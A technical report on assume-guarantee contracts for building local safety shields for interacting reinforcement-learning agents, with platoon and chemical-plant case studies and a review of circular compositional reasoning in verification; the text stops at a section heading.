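# Assume-guarantee contracts for synthesizing interacting shields

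## What is a shield, and why do interacting agents need contracts?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and over many rounds the agent tends to learn behaviour that earns more reward. It can crash during this process. Engineers can add a penalty for crashing, but the agent will still try some bad actions while exploring, and training doesn't prove that it has stopped taking them. A shield is a rule, separate from the agent, that specifies which actions the agent may take in each state. Engineers compute it beforehand from a model of the environment and a formal specification. The agent can still learn freely among the allowed actions.

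*Shield Synthesis* (2015) set out the method for reactive systems such as hardware designs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended it to learning agents. The theory is simpler for a single agent than for several agents in one environment, where whether one robot may enter a junction depends on what another does at the same moment. An assume-guarantee contract is one way to handle such cases. It specifies what each agent's shield may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return.

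### A game against everything the agent does not control

The model behind a shield consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the set of possible successors for each state and action. When there are several agents, each action is a joint action, which lists one choice per agent. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) starts from a Markov decision process, the usual probabilistic model in reinforcement learning, and keeps only which transitions have a probability above zero, so a gust of wind that comes once in a million flights is treated the same as one that comes every time.

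The specification is normally a safety property, a requirement whose violation is always visible after finitely many steps. Examples are "never collide", "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", and "reach the target within 30 minutes", since after 30 minutes anyone can see whether the drone got there. With no deadline, "eventually reach the target" is a liveness property. No finite run violates it, because the drone might still arrive. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, that a shield can keep an agent out of states where the goal has become impossible (an empty battery, say), but that reaching the goal takes further assumptions about how the agent behaves. Specifications in the GR(1) class can require such goals directly. For plain safety, a standard construction turns the property into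 an automaton and combines it with the model, so that the shield only has to avoid a set of unsafe states.

To avoid unsafe states, a shield has to act early. A car heading for a cliff must brake well before the edge, so a shield that blocked only the final metre would be useless. The shield computation therefore treats the problem as a two-player game. In each state, the agent picks an action and an opponent picks one of the possible successor states. The agent loses if the play ever enters an unsafe state. The opponent represents everything the agent does not control, such as wind, sensor noise and other traffic.

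The set of states from which the agent can win this game is the winning region, W. To find it, one starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those from which the opponent can force the play out of the set:

- W₀ = the safe states
- Wₖ₊₁ = the states s in Wₖ that have some action whose possible successors all lie in Wₖ

Because the number of states is finite, some round eventually deletes nothing, and W is the set of states that remain. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone on a grid of cells, where a south-west wind can push the drone north-east whenever it moves north or east. From cell 4A the drone can fly north or east, and in both cases the wind can push it into cell 5B, which contains a building. The first round therefore deletes 4A, although nothing bad has happened there yet. The second round deletes the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two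 moves, and the third deletes those from which it can force one in three. Computing W takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

In each state of W, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible successors all lie in W. There is always at least one such action, since otherwise an earlier round would have removed the state. This shield is the union of all safe shields, so it is the unique most permissive one. The union is itself safe because every action that a safe shield allows leads back into W. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a matching result about interference: for every action their shield blocks, there is an environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far in which that action brings a non-zero chance of violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

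In their water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit, which isn't written in the specification, follows from the fact that three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

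A shield's protection depends on how accurate its model is. If the model leaves out a way for the tank to fill, the shield will not protect against it.

### Two troubles with a central shield

Multi-agent shielding for reinforcement learning began with *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents a central shield, which observes the whole state and restricts the joint action of all agents. It also presents a version with several shields, each monitoring one region of the map, which agents ask to join and leave at the borders. In theory, the central shield needs no new method, because we can treat all the agents as a single player whose moves are joint actions and solve the same game.

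In practice the game gets too big to solve. Solving time is linear in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At ten values per variable, three variables give a thousand states and ten give ten billion. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with five moves each have 25 joint actions, and six such agents have 15,625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for a platoon of three cars, only two of which have a controller. The global state has five variables, and each car observes three of them. The researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent of it done. After they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 to 50, it finished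 in 78 minutes, while shields for the individual cars took 3 seconds.

The other problem with a central shield is communication. Checking whether a combination of actions is safe requires every agent's intended action, so the agents must communicate with the shield, or with each other, at every step. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives two reasons for this. First, the safe choices of one agent may depend on the choices of the rest. Second, an agent may be unable to tell which internal state the shield is in. Suppose several agents each operate a valve, and each can see the water flowing through every valve but not whether the others' valves are open. Flow through an open valve is random, so a dry pipe might mean that the valve is closed or that it is open with no flow. If the shield's state depends on who opened which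 valve, an agent cannot work out that state on its own, and so cannot look up which actions are allowed next.

Ideally, each agent would instead have a local shield, which uses only what that agent observes and restricts only that agent's actions. Together, the agents' local shields form a distributed shield.

### Two agents who each pick 0 or 1

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the smallest example that shows the difficulty. Two agents each pick 0 or 1 at the same time, and the only unsafe outcome is that both pick 1. For instance, 1 could mean "enter the junction" and 0 could mean "wait".

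| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 picks 1** | safe | unsafe |

A central shield can allow exactly the three safe pairs, but local shields cannot. If each agent chooses freely from its own list, any combination of one entry from each list can occur. A set of joint actions with this form is called an action rectangle. The three safe pairs are not a rectangle, because allowing both (1,0) and (0,1) requires each list to contain both 0 and 1, which also allows the unsafe pair (1,1).

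One way to build the lists is to allow an action whenever some choice by the teammate makes it safe. Both lists are then {0,1}, so the agents can collide. Brorholt and colleagues use a system with this structure to show that such a projection is unsound. Another way is to allow an action only when every choice by the teammate leaves it safe. This is sound, but it removes 1 from both lists. The only joint action left is (0,0), so both agents wait at the empty junction forever. If the team gets its best reward from (1,0), the shield blocks the best safe behaviour.

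A middle option is to let only one agent choose 1. The lists {0,1} for agent 1 and {0} for agent 2 give the safe rectangle {(0,0), (1,0)}, and swapping the agents gives {(0,0), (0,1)}, which is also safe. These are the two largest safe rectangles, and each favours one agent. Unlike in the single-agent case, there is no unique best shield, because neither rectangle can be enlarged without becoming unsafe and their union is not a rectangle. If the agents choose separately, each may take its list from the rectangle that favours it. Both lists are then {0,1}, which allows the collision (1,1) again. To prevent this, one agent has to commit to 0, and the other agent's shield has to be able to rely on that commitment.

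The loss grows with the number of agents. If ten agents approach the junction and at most one may enter, there are eleven safe joint actions (everybody waits, or exactly one goes), but the largest safe rectangle contains only two of them. Some specifications cause a greater loss. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a given action. If any agent is free to choose whether to pick that action, changing its choice makes the count odd, so every safe rectangle consists of a single joint action.

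### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues build local shields without contracts by first computing a central shield in the ordinary way and then splitting it into local ones. Synthesizing a distributed shield directly is hard and may be undecidable in some cases. Computing the central shield first at least gives a clear answer when none exists, because then no distributed shield exists either.

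The algorithm does the cutting separately for each state of the central shield and each observation that can occur there. It picks an arbitrary safe joint action and gives each agent a list containing only its own part of that action. Then it goes through the agents in turn and tries to add further actions one at a time. For each candidate, it forms all the new joint actions that the addition would make possible, given the lists so far. It keeps the candidate only if all of these joint actions are safe and each agent could still tell from the next observation alone which state the shield has moved to.

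On the junction example, the algorithm might start from (0,0). It tries 1 for agent 1, which adds only (1,0), and accepts. It then tries 1 for agent 2, which would add (0,1) and (1,1), and rejects. Agent 1 ends up with {0,1} and agent 2 with {0}. If the algorithm had considered agent 2 first, the sets would have been swapped. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent "right of way". Which agent makes the commitment therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm considers them, not on the team's reward.

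Splitting the shield reduces the agents' freedom to act. In grid worlds where two agents with five moves each must not collide, the central shield allowed 23.30 joint actions on average and the distributed one 22.07. In a second domain, where the agents had momentum, the figures were 21.67 and 20.81. Agents trained under the two kinds of shield earned broadly similar returns, with the distributed shield ahead on some maps and behind on others, and no violations occurred under either. That is a good result for a method that needs no communication, but the averages make it look a little better than it is because they include the many shield states in which the agents are far apart and have nothing to coordinate. The restrictions take effect when two agents are close together and want the same cell, which is also where the best team behaviour is most likely to need coordination.

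Building the central shield takes longer than splitting it. Splitting takes time linear in the number of state and observation pairs, and in the grid worlds it ran in under 30 seconds, against about five minutes for building the central shield. But the central shield has to be built first, and it grows exponentially. With only two agents, the one for the grid worlds had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the one with momentum had 170,348. The method also requires all agents to observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) covers the case where they do not.

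Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this kind of approach can fail when agents see little of their surroundings. They too start from a global shield and, at each point, choose a largest rectangle inside the safe joint actions (in the junction example, the largest rectangles are tied). Each agent then tracks every global shield state consistent with its own observations and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In tests with three randomly acting agents on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells, there were no collisions. But when the agents could see only one cell around them, the more permissive shield left some agent with no allowed action in 41.4 percent of runs. With a radius of two cells, this fell to 2.2 percent. A more cautious shield never failed in this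 way, but all the agents reached their targets in less than 1 percent of runs.

In Yang and Yoshida's most instructive case, the two agents see nothing. Their observation never changes, so no rule based on the current observation alone can help. The agents can't communicate either, so the designer coordinates them before the run by writing down a sequence of safe positions for them to pass through. Each local shield then follows that sequence.

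### What a contract adds

A contract makes that kind of prior agreement explicit, and states it in a form that one can check. The notation comes from program verification. ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means "assuming A, component C guarantees G". Write p₁ and p₂ for the choices of the two agents at the junction. One possible contract is then

- ⟨true⟩ agent 2 ⟨always p₂ = 0⟩
- ⟨always p₂ = 0⟩ agent 1 ⟨never (1,1)⟩

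The assumption "true" always holds, so agent 2 must keep its promise whatever agent 1 does. Its shield does this simply by allowing only 0. Agent 1's shield can rely on that promise and allow both 0 and 1. Together, the two lines imply that the agents never play (1,1), and neither agent needs to observe or communicate with the other. An agent's obligation is the formula that the contract requires it to keep true, here "always p₂ = 0" for agent 2.

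At any single moment this still yields a rectangle, because the agents choose independently, but somebody can now pick the rectangle for a reason. If the team does best with (1,0), agent 2 should promise 0. Obligations can also vary over time. Given a shared clock, agent 2 could promise 0 on even steps and agent 1 could promise 0 on odd ones, so that both get through the junction.

In the game, an assumption takes moves away from the opponent. Without one, agent 1's shield must win even if agent 2 enters the junction at the worst possible time. Once the shield may assume p₂ = 0, the successors in which agent 2 enters disappear from agent 1's model. With fewer successors, the deletion rounds remove no more states than before, so the winning region stays the same or grows. Sometimes the assumption determines whether a shield exists at all. For example, a car in the middle of a platoon has no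 shield unless it may assume that the car behind will not ram it. However, the agent that makes the promise has fewer actions available.

Brorholt and colleagues call this coordination, by which they mean an agreement reached offline on "who does what", with no messages at run time. It also avoids the first problem with central shields. Their method computes each local shield from a game over only the variables that its agent observes, so it doesn't need to build the huge central game first.

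Contracts are harder to use here than in ordinary verification for two reasons. First, ordinary verification checks whether a finished program C keeps its guarantee, whereas here C is an agent that has yet to learn its behaviour, and only its shield will be fixed. The guarantee must therefore hold for every action the shield allows, whatever the agent learns. Second, the agents' guarantees may depend on each other. In the junction contract, agent 2 relies on nobody, so the argument runs in one direction. But if each agent's guarantee held only as long as the other kept its own, the argument would be circular, and circular reasoning is unsound in general. Adalat and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying all the obligations at once.

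Someone also has to devise the contract. Brorholt and colleagues take the guarantees as given and call finding them "an art".

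## How can one shield rely on another's promise?

In the junction contract, agent 2 keeps its promise whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1's shield can rely on it. Brorholt and colleagues extend this pattern to any number of agents. They number the agents from 1 to n, give each one a guarantee, and let agent i rely only on the guarantees of lower-numbered agents. This report calls this ordered reliance. Agent 1 relies on no other agent, and no guarantee can depend on itself, as it could in a circular argument.

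### From safe states to safe observations

A state of the system is a list of values, such as the speeds of all the cars on a road and the gaps between them. Each agent sees only some of these values. Agent i's projection, prjᵢ, is the function that keeps the values the agent sees and drops the rest.

A local shield has to decide from the observation alone, so someone must translate the set of safe states, φ, into a set of safe observations. The obvious translation counts an observation as safe if at least one safe state produces it:

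- prj(φ) = the observations o such that some state s in φ has prj(s) = o

Brorholt and colleagues show why this fails with a two-bit version of the junction, in which each agent sets and sees one bit and only the state (1,1) is unsafe. Each value of each bit occurs in some safe state, so prj(φ) = {0,1} for both agents. No observation counts as unsafe for either agent, so the system can reach (1,1).

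The restricted projection counts an observation as safe only if every state that produces it is safe:

- restricted prj(φ) = the observations o such that every state s with prj(s) = o lies in φ

In the two-bit example this is {0}, because an agent that sees a 1 might be in (1,1). Both bits then stay at 0, which is safe but useless, as at the junction.

The two projections coincide when a property concerns only variables that the agent sees. An agent that reads its own gauge can check "my tank holds less than 50 litres", so projecting the property loses nothing. For this reason the method uses a separate property φᵢ for each agent, and together these properties must imply the global requirement. Formally, every φᵢ could be the whole global property, but for a line of cars the restricted projection of "no two cars collide" is empty, because whatever one driver sees, two other cars may already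 have collided.

### Local shields without promises

Besides a set of safe observations, projection gives the agent the local model it needs to play the safety game. The local model contains a move from observation o to observation o′ under the agent's action a whenever some full state, joint action and successor would produce that move. The opponent in the local game therefore controls the other agents' actions and all the hidden variables. It can change the hidden values between steps because the local model doesn't track them. Every run of the real system has a counterpart in the local model, but the local model usually also has runs that the real system can't produce. These extra runs can make a local shield overcautious, but never unsafe.

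Brorholt and colleagues prove the safety part as a lemma. If agent i's local shield keeps the local model inside the restricted projection of φᵢ, it also keeps the full system inside φᵢ, whatever the other agents do. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose agent i obeys its shield in a run that still reaches a state s outside φᵢ. The projection of this run for agent i is a run of the local model that the shield allows. It ends in an observation that s produces, and the restricted projection excludes every observation that an unsafe state can produce. So the shield would have failed in the local model, which contradicts the assumption. The last step fails with the ordinary projection, because a safe state might produce the same observation as s.

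If every agent has such a shield, all the properties φᵢ hold at the same time. This theorem about distributed shields needs no contract, but it is often of little use because the local shields may not exist. An agent that must prepare for anything the others might do can easily have no safe action.

### The rule

Ordered reliance removes some of the opponent's moves before the local game starts. For each agent i, the rule is:

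1. Take the full system and the guarantees φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ of the earlier agents.
2. Find the most permissive shield that enforces all of these guarantees, and delete every transition it blocks.
3. Project the remaining system to agent i's observations.
4. Solve the safety game there for the restricted projection of φᵢ. The solution is agent i's local shield.

The list of earlier guarantees is empty for agent 1, so the second step deletes nothing. By the theorem, if every agent has such a local shield and the combined shield exists, the combined shield keeps the full system inside every φᵢ.

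The rule uses the most permissive shield because it is unique and removes as little as possible. As a result, agent i's shield relies only on agent j keeping its guarantee, not on how it does so. Agent i's shield remains valid whatever behaviour agent j learns, as long as agent j's own shield allows it.

Taken literally, the second step is a central computation on the whole state, which local shields are meant to avoid. A looser model also works, because a shield that is safe in a system with more transitions is safe in one with fewer. An engineer can therefore write the local model directly and remove only the moves that clearly break an earlier guarantee. The experiments must have used some such shortcut, since their local shields took seconds to compute.

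### Why the rule is sound

Under the rule, agent i's shield is designed for a system in which an ideal, most permissive shield enforces the earlier guarantees. In operation, the earlier agents' local shields take the place of that ideal shield. The proof has to account for this difference, and it does so by going through the agents in order.

For agent 1, the lemma applies directly, so φ₁ holds in the full system whatever the other agents do.

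Suppose the local shields of agents 1 to i−1 together enforce φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁. Together they then form a safe shield for these guarantees. The ideal shield is the most permissive safe shield, so it allows every transition that the local shields allow. By the lemma, agent i's shield ensures φᵢ under the ideal shield. Replacing the ideal shield with the local shields can only remove transitions, which never creates a new run, so φᵢ still holds. The local shields of agents 1 to i therefore enforce φ₁, …, φᵢ, and the same step works for agent i+1.

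The theorem requires that the combined shield exists. The combined shield allows a joint action if each agent's local shield allows that agent's part of it, and it exists if there is at least one such joint action in every state the system can reach. Each local shield restricts only its own agent, so the condition fails only where some agent has no allowed action left, as happened to the agents with a short field of view in Yang and Yoshida's tests. Without the condition, the theorem would be nearly useless, because shields that block every action also prevent every unsafe state.

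### Ten cars in a line

The main case study is a platoon of cars with adaptive cruise control, numbered 1 to n from back to front. The environment drives the front car, choosing at random whether to brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². Braking gets double weight when the car is faster than 10 m/s, and accelerating gets double weight when it is rolling backwards. Each of the other cars has its own agent, which sees the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap dᵢ between them. The agent's property is 0 < dᵢ < 200. The upper limit prevents a car from satisfying the property by staying far behind.

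A car i in the middle can see everything its property mentions, so translating the property into observations loses nothing. Car i still has no local shield, because the opponent in its local model controls car i−1, the car behind, and can drive it into car i. Car i can't see this coming, and no choice of acceleration prevents it. After the crash, car i can no longer control its distance to the car in front, so the opponent can force a violation.

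But car i−1 guarantees to keep the gap between itself and car i above zero. Once car i's shield can assume this, its local model no longer includes collisions from behind. No shield in the chain assumes that the car in front drives sensibly, so car i must still handle that car braking or accelerating at the worst moment. It can do so by keeping a distance that suits the two cars' current speeds. The chain starts at car 1, which has no car behind it.

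All the agents see the same kinds of variables and have the same kind of property, so a single local shield can serve them all. Brorholt and colleagues computed it for the full range of gaps in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars. Even nine such computations would have taken only about a minute. A central shield for this platoon would have to cover 19 variables (ten speeds and nine gaps), and at the full range of gaps, five variables were already too many. The only direct comparison of running times is therefore for three cars with gaps of at most 50, where the local shield was about 1,500 times faster to compute.

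The factor doesn't measure how much freedom the cars lose under local shields. A central shield could permit combinations of actions that are safe only when the cars act together, such as driving closer because all of them will brake at the same moment. Nobody could compute the central shield for the full problem, so the loss there is unknown.

### A chemical plant

In the platoon, the guarantees can be taken directly from the global requirement, but the second case study needs some that the global requirement doesn't contain. In this case study, a network of ten production units, each with a storage tank, supplies two consumers, A and B, whose demand varies over time. Every half second, each unit's agent decides which of its three inflows to open, which gives more than a billion joint actions. The inflows bring either free material from other units or material bought from outside providers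 at a price that changes periodically. A unit cannot stop the flow out of its own tank. Each agent sees only a shared timer and the volume in its own tank.

The global requirement is that no tank reaches 50 litres and that units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, never run empty. Unit 9 can't guarantee its part of this alone. The flow through each pipe varies at random between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second. Consumer A can draw two flows from unit 9 at once, a total of at least 4.3 litres a second, but the unit's only outside provider delivers at most 3.15. If the other units that feed unit 9 run dry, unit 9 must eventually run dry too.

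Brorholt and colleagues therefore strengthen the requirement. Every unit must keep its volume between 0 and 50, including the eight units that the original requirement allowed to run empty. Units 1 to 3 can guarantee this without assumptions. Units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 don't run empty, and so on up to units 9 and 10. The assumption is just strong enough because, with all three inflows working, unit 9 receives at least 6.45 litres a second, while two outflows take at most 6.3.

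Each unit has either one or two outflows, so two kinds of local shield are enough for the whole plant. Computing them took less than a second, while computing a central shield was again infeasible.

In the plant, the guarantee that unit 1 never runs empty exists only to make shields possible further down the network. The operator didn't ask for it and it doesn't benefit unit 1, but unit 1's agent has to keep material in stock to meet it, even when buying is expensive.

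### Training the agents one after another

The agents still have to learn which of the allowed actions to take. If they all learn at once, each gathers experience with teammates whose behaviour will soon change. Brorholt and colleagues therefore propose cascading learning, which trains the agents one at a time.

A dependency graph determines the order of training. Agent i depends on agent j if a change in agent j's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can change the probability of anything that agent i observes. The algorithm picks an agent that depends on none of the others still waiting for training. It trains this agent while the waiting agents act at random, which makes no difference because they can't affect it. Then it freezes the trained policy, treats it as part of the environment and moves on to the next agent. If every waiting agent depends on another waiting agent, the algorithm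 stops with an error.

The shields help make the graph acyclic. Without shields, each car in a platoon depends on the car in front, which it follows, and on the car behind, which might hit it, so neighbouring cars depend on each other. With shields, the car behind never hits anything, so each car depends only on the cars ahead.

Training therefore runs in the opposite direction to the guarantees. In the plant, unit 1 is first in the order of guarantees, but training starts at unit 10 and works back to unit 1. Because the upstream units never run dry, only the consumers affect units 9 and 10, whereas a unit further up has its tank drained by the units it supplies. The two orders can differ because a shield, unlike a policy, does not depend on what the other agents have learned. A following car's shield holds however the car in front drives, so it can be ready before that car has learned anything.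 The following car's policy should suit the way the car in front actually drives, so it has to be trained after that car.

Brorholt and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. The first is that each agent trains in-distribution, meaning that its observations have the same probabilities during training as they do later, when all the agents use their final policies. This holds for any acyclic dependency graph, because every agent that can influence agent i already has its final policy when agent i trains.

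The second result is that the trained policies are Pareto optimal, so no change can make some agents better off without making another worse off. Under any other set of policies, the first agent in the training order whose policy differs does worse, because everything it depends on is unchanged and its original policy was the only best reply. Besides an acyclic graph, this argument requires each training run to converge to an optimum and that optimum to be unique. Practical learning methods rarely come with a proof of either.

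Pareto optimality is also a modest goal. Each agent minimises its own cost and ignores the cost it causes to others. If the first car behind the leader could greatly help the eight cars behind it by following slightly less closely, cascading learning would not teach it to do so, and the result would still count as Pareto optimal. Brorholt and colleagues say that the policies are not globally optimal.

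### What the trained agents achieved

The platoon agents learn to minimize the sum of all gaps between vehicles over a 100-second episode, and the plant agents learn to minimize the money spent on outside providers. Brorholt and colleagues compared cascading learning with a centralized learner that picks all agents' actions together. Both used shields. They also trained agents without shields using MAPPO, a widely used deep-learning method for multiple agents, and added a penalty for every step in an unsafe state.

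| Method | Shields | Platoon cost | Plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized learner | yes | barely below 71,871, the average for random driving | 292 |
| Cascading learning, best result | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| MAPPO, best result | no | 16,854 | 291 |

The first two rows use the same learning tool, the same shields and the same total number of training episodes, so the difference between them is good evidence that training the agents separately works better. On the platoon, the centralized learner did not improve with more training, probably because it had too many combinations of states and actions to explore.

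In the platoon, the best MAPPO policy outperformed cascading learning. If one counts the gaps once a second, its cars drove about 19 metres apart on average, against 29 for cascading learning and 80 for random driving. Brorholt and colleagues found that the cars under this policy followed very closely despite the risk of a crash. Results also varied a lot between MAPPO runs, and many ended with costs above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties. The share of safe episodes rose with training, but a significant number of violations remained, while the shielded agents had none. Part of the extra 10 metres is thus needed to stay safe against the worst thing the car in front could do. It is hard to tell how much, because MAPPO also learns differently and the comparison doesn't include shielded MAPPO agents.

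Shielding did not hurt performance in the plant, where the shielded agents spent about 41 percent less than the best unshielded ones. Agents there keep spending low by taking free material from other units, and the guarantees that make the plant safe also ensure that free material is available.

### Guarantees written by hand, in an order that must exist

The method takes the guarantees and their order as inputs. If an early guarantee is too weak, no shield exists for a later agent that relies on it. If it is too strong, no shield exists for the agent that must keep it. In both case studies, the right choice was fairly natural. The platoon's guarantees are the global requirement split by car, and the plant's add only the condition that no agent runs dry.

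Ordinary verification has better tools for this step. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that its rule for two components is complete as well as sound, so whenever the whole system is correct, some assumption can be used to prove it. In the worst case, the second component can serve as its own assumption. In practice, the assumption should be much smaller but still capture the relevant behaviour. Finding one by hand is far from trivial, but algorithms can do it by working from the finished component. Shielding has no finished component to work from, so Brorholt and colleagues suggest trial and error, perhaps with a genetic algorithm. Adalat and colleagues, who reuse a three-car version of the platoon, instead search automatically through a finite set of candidate obligations.

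Some systems have no suitable order. Suppose the ten cars drive on a ring road, each with its own agent. Every car now has another car behind it, and its shield needs the assumption that this car will not hit it, so no last car can make the first promise unconditionally. If car 1 relies on car 10, car 10 on car 9, and so on down to car 2, which relies on car 1, then the promise of car 1 depends on itself.

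## When is it sound for shields to rely on each other?

On the ring road, each car can keep its promise as long as the car behind keeps its own. It is tempting to conclude that all the cars keep their promises. For two components, the rule behind this conclusion would be:

- if ⟨G₂⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩,
- then C₁ and C₂ running together guarantee both G₁ and G₂, without any assumption.

In mutual reliance, components rely on one another's guarantees in a cycle. This circular rule is unsound as it stands, but a small change makes it sound for safety properties.

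### Two small failures

Suppose component C₁ sets a variable x and C₂ sets a variable y, and each variable is 0 or 1. Within the same step, C₁ copies y to x and C₂ copies x to y. If y is always 0, then C₁ keeps x at 0, and if x is always 0, then C₂ keeps y at 0. Each component therefore guarantees that its own variable is always 0, assuming the other variable is too, and the rule implies that both stay at 0. But the components only ensure that x equals y, so both variables can be 1 forever.

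*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the other failure. Each component now copies the other's previous value, and both variables start at 0. With this delay, both components do satisfy the guarantee "always 0". But suppose each component's guarantee is instead that its variable is eventually 1. If y is ever 1, C₁ copies it, so C₁ satisfies its guarantee if C₂ does, and vice versa. By the rule, both variables should eventually reach 1, but they stay at 0 forever because each component keeps copying the other's 0.

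The delay matters for "always 0" because the first component to violate it would have to write a 1 while the other variable had only ever been 0, and a component that copies old values can't do that. When the components copy within the same step, both can violate it at once, so neither has to be first. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so a violation, which Abadi and Lamport call a "sin of omission", doesn't happen at any particular moment.

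### Keeping a promise one step longer

The classical repair requires each component to keep its guarantee slightly longer than its assumption holds. Call the initial state step 0. A safety property holds through step t if the run has not violated it by then. Component i, with assumption Aᵢ and guarantee Gᵢ, must now satisfy two conditions:

- Gᵢ holds at step 0.
- For every t, if Aᵢ has held through step t, then Gᵢ holds through step t+1.

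In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy used a version of this for processes that exchange messages. The guarantee must hold before any message has passed, and after each new message if the assumption held up to that message. Abadi and Lamport applied the idea in temporal logic, where specifications describe whole runs.

Suppose every assumption Aᵢ follows from the other components' guarantees. Then all the guarantees hold forever, by induction over time:

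1. At step 0, every guarantee holds by the first condition.
2. Suppose all the guarantees have held through step t. Then all the assumptions have held through step t as well, so by the second condition every guarantee holds through step t+1.
3. So no finite part of the run violates any guarantee. Since the guarantees are safety properties, the whole run satisfies them.

The first line uses the initial state. If both delayed copiers start at 1, they keep copying 1s. For shields, the system must start in a state from which every agent can keep its obligation.

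The second line uses the delay. When C₁ copies y within the same step, x at step t+1 depends on y at step t+1, so knowing that y was 0 through step t isn't enough to determine x at step t+1. C₁ therefore doesn't satisfy the second condition, and the repaired rule doesn't apply. Abadi and Lamport give another way to establish the condition. If a component keeps its guarantee as long as its assumption holds, and no single step can break both, then the guarantee must outlast the assumption by a step. This works well for programs that take turns, since each step then changes the output of only one component.

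A specification may have to state explicitly that components take turns. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues in series, each with room for N items. Together they should behave like one queue with room for 2N+1, because the link between them holds one item. In a specification where components take turns, this follows only with an explicit condition that no step changes the outputs of two components at once. Otherwise, such a step could break the second queue's assumption without breaking the large queue's assumption, and the second queue could then output anything.

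The proof also requires the system to have a next step. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) describes two processes that share a variable x. Whenever x is 0, one process requires it to become 1 and the other requires it to stay 0. Each process can run on its own, but together they have no next state. The induction then proves nothing useful, because a system that has stopped violates no safety property. Namjoshi and Trefler exclude such combinations from the start.

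The third line fails for liveness. A finite run cannot violate "eventually 1", so the first two lines are trivially true for this promise and don't show that any component keeps it. Abadi and Lamport's theorem therefore allows components to guarantee liveness, but requires their assumptions about each other to follow from the safety parts of the guarantees alone.

Real systems contain such cycles. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time computers. Its clocks stay synchronized only if the computers agree on which of them are working, and they can agree on this only if their clocks are synchronized. But synchronization in round t depends on the agreement in round t−1, which depends on synchronization in round t−2, and so on back to the start.

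### Mutual promises that something will happen

*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) extends the induction to liveness. The properties in its rule have the form "at every time t, p holds", where p may refer to the future. For example, p could be "if a request is waiting now, it will eventually get an answer". The induction runs over t, the time at which the request is waiting, and the answer may come at any later time.

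To use the rule, one first puts the properties in an order with no infinite descending chain. When proving p at time t, one may assume any of the properties at all times up to t−1, including p itself. At time t, one may assume only properties that come before p in the order. In temporal logic, the condition to check for each p is:

- not (D until (E and not p))

Here D is the set of properties assumed at earlier times, and E is the set assumed at the current time. The formula excludes any run in which D holds until a moment when E holds but p fails.

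Namjoshi and Trefler prove the rule by contradiction. Suppose some property fails, and let t be the first time any property does. Among the properties that fail at t, let p be one with no other failing property before it in the order. Every property in D held before t, since nothing had failed yet. Every property in E holds at t, since it comes before p in the order. So by the condition, p holds at t, which contradicts the choice of p. Rushby checked the two-component version of the rule with a theorem prover, and the proof is a short induction over time.

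McMillan applied the rule to a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction waits in a slot for its inputs, which may be the results of other instructions. Proving that every instruction finishes therefore requires assuming that its inputs arrive, which in turn requires assuming that other instructions finish. This circular reasoning is sound because an instruction always enters the processor at least one time unit after the instructions that produce its inputs. The proof for an instruction that enters at time t only has to assume that instructions that entered by time t−1 finish. The proof covers any number of registers, slots and execution units. McMillan's tool reduced it to five checks, which took 3.2 seconds in total on a computer of the time.

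The same pattern would work for robots that queue at a junction. If each robot waits only for robots that arrived earlier, we can prove that it eventually crosses by assuming that the earlier arrivals do. If two robots can arrive in the same step, they need a fixed priority, which serves the same purpose as McMillan's order.

The rule correctly rejects the two copiers that both wait for a 1. At time 0, the first component in the order has no earlier times to rely on and can't assume anything about the other component at the current time. It would have to guarantee on its own that its variable will reach 1, which it can't do.

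### Promises that the goal doesn't mention

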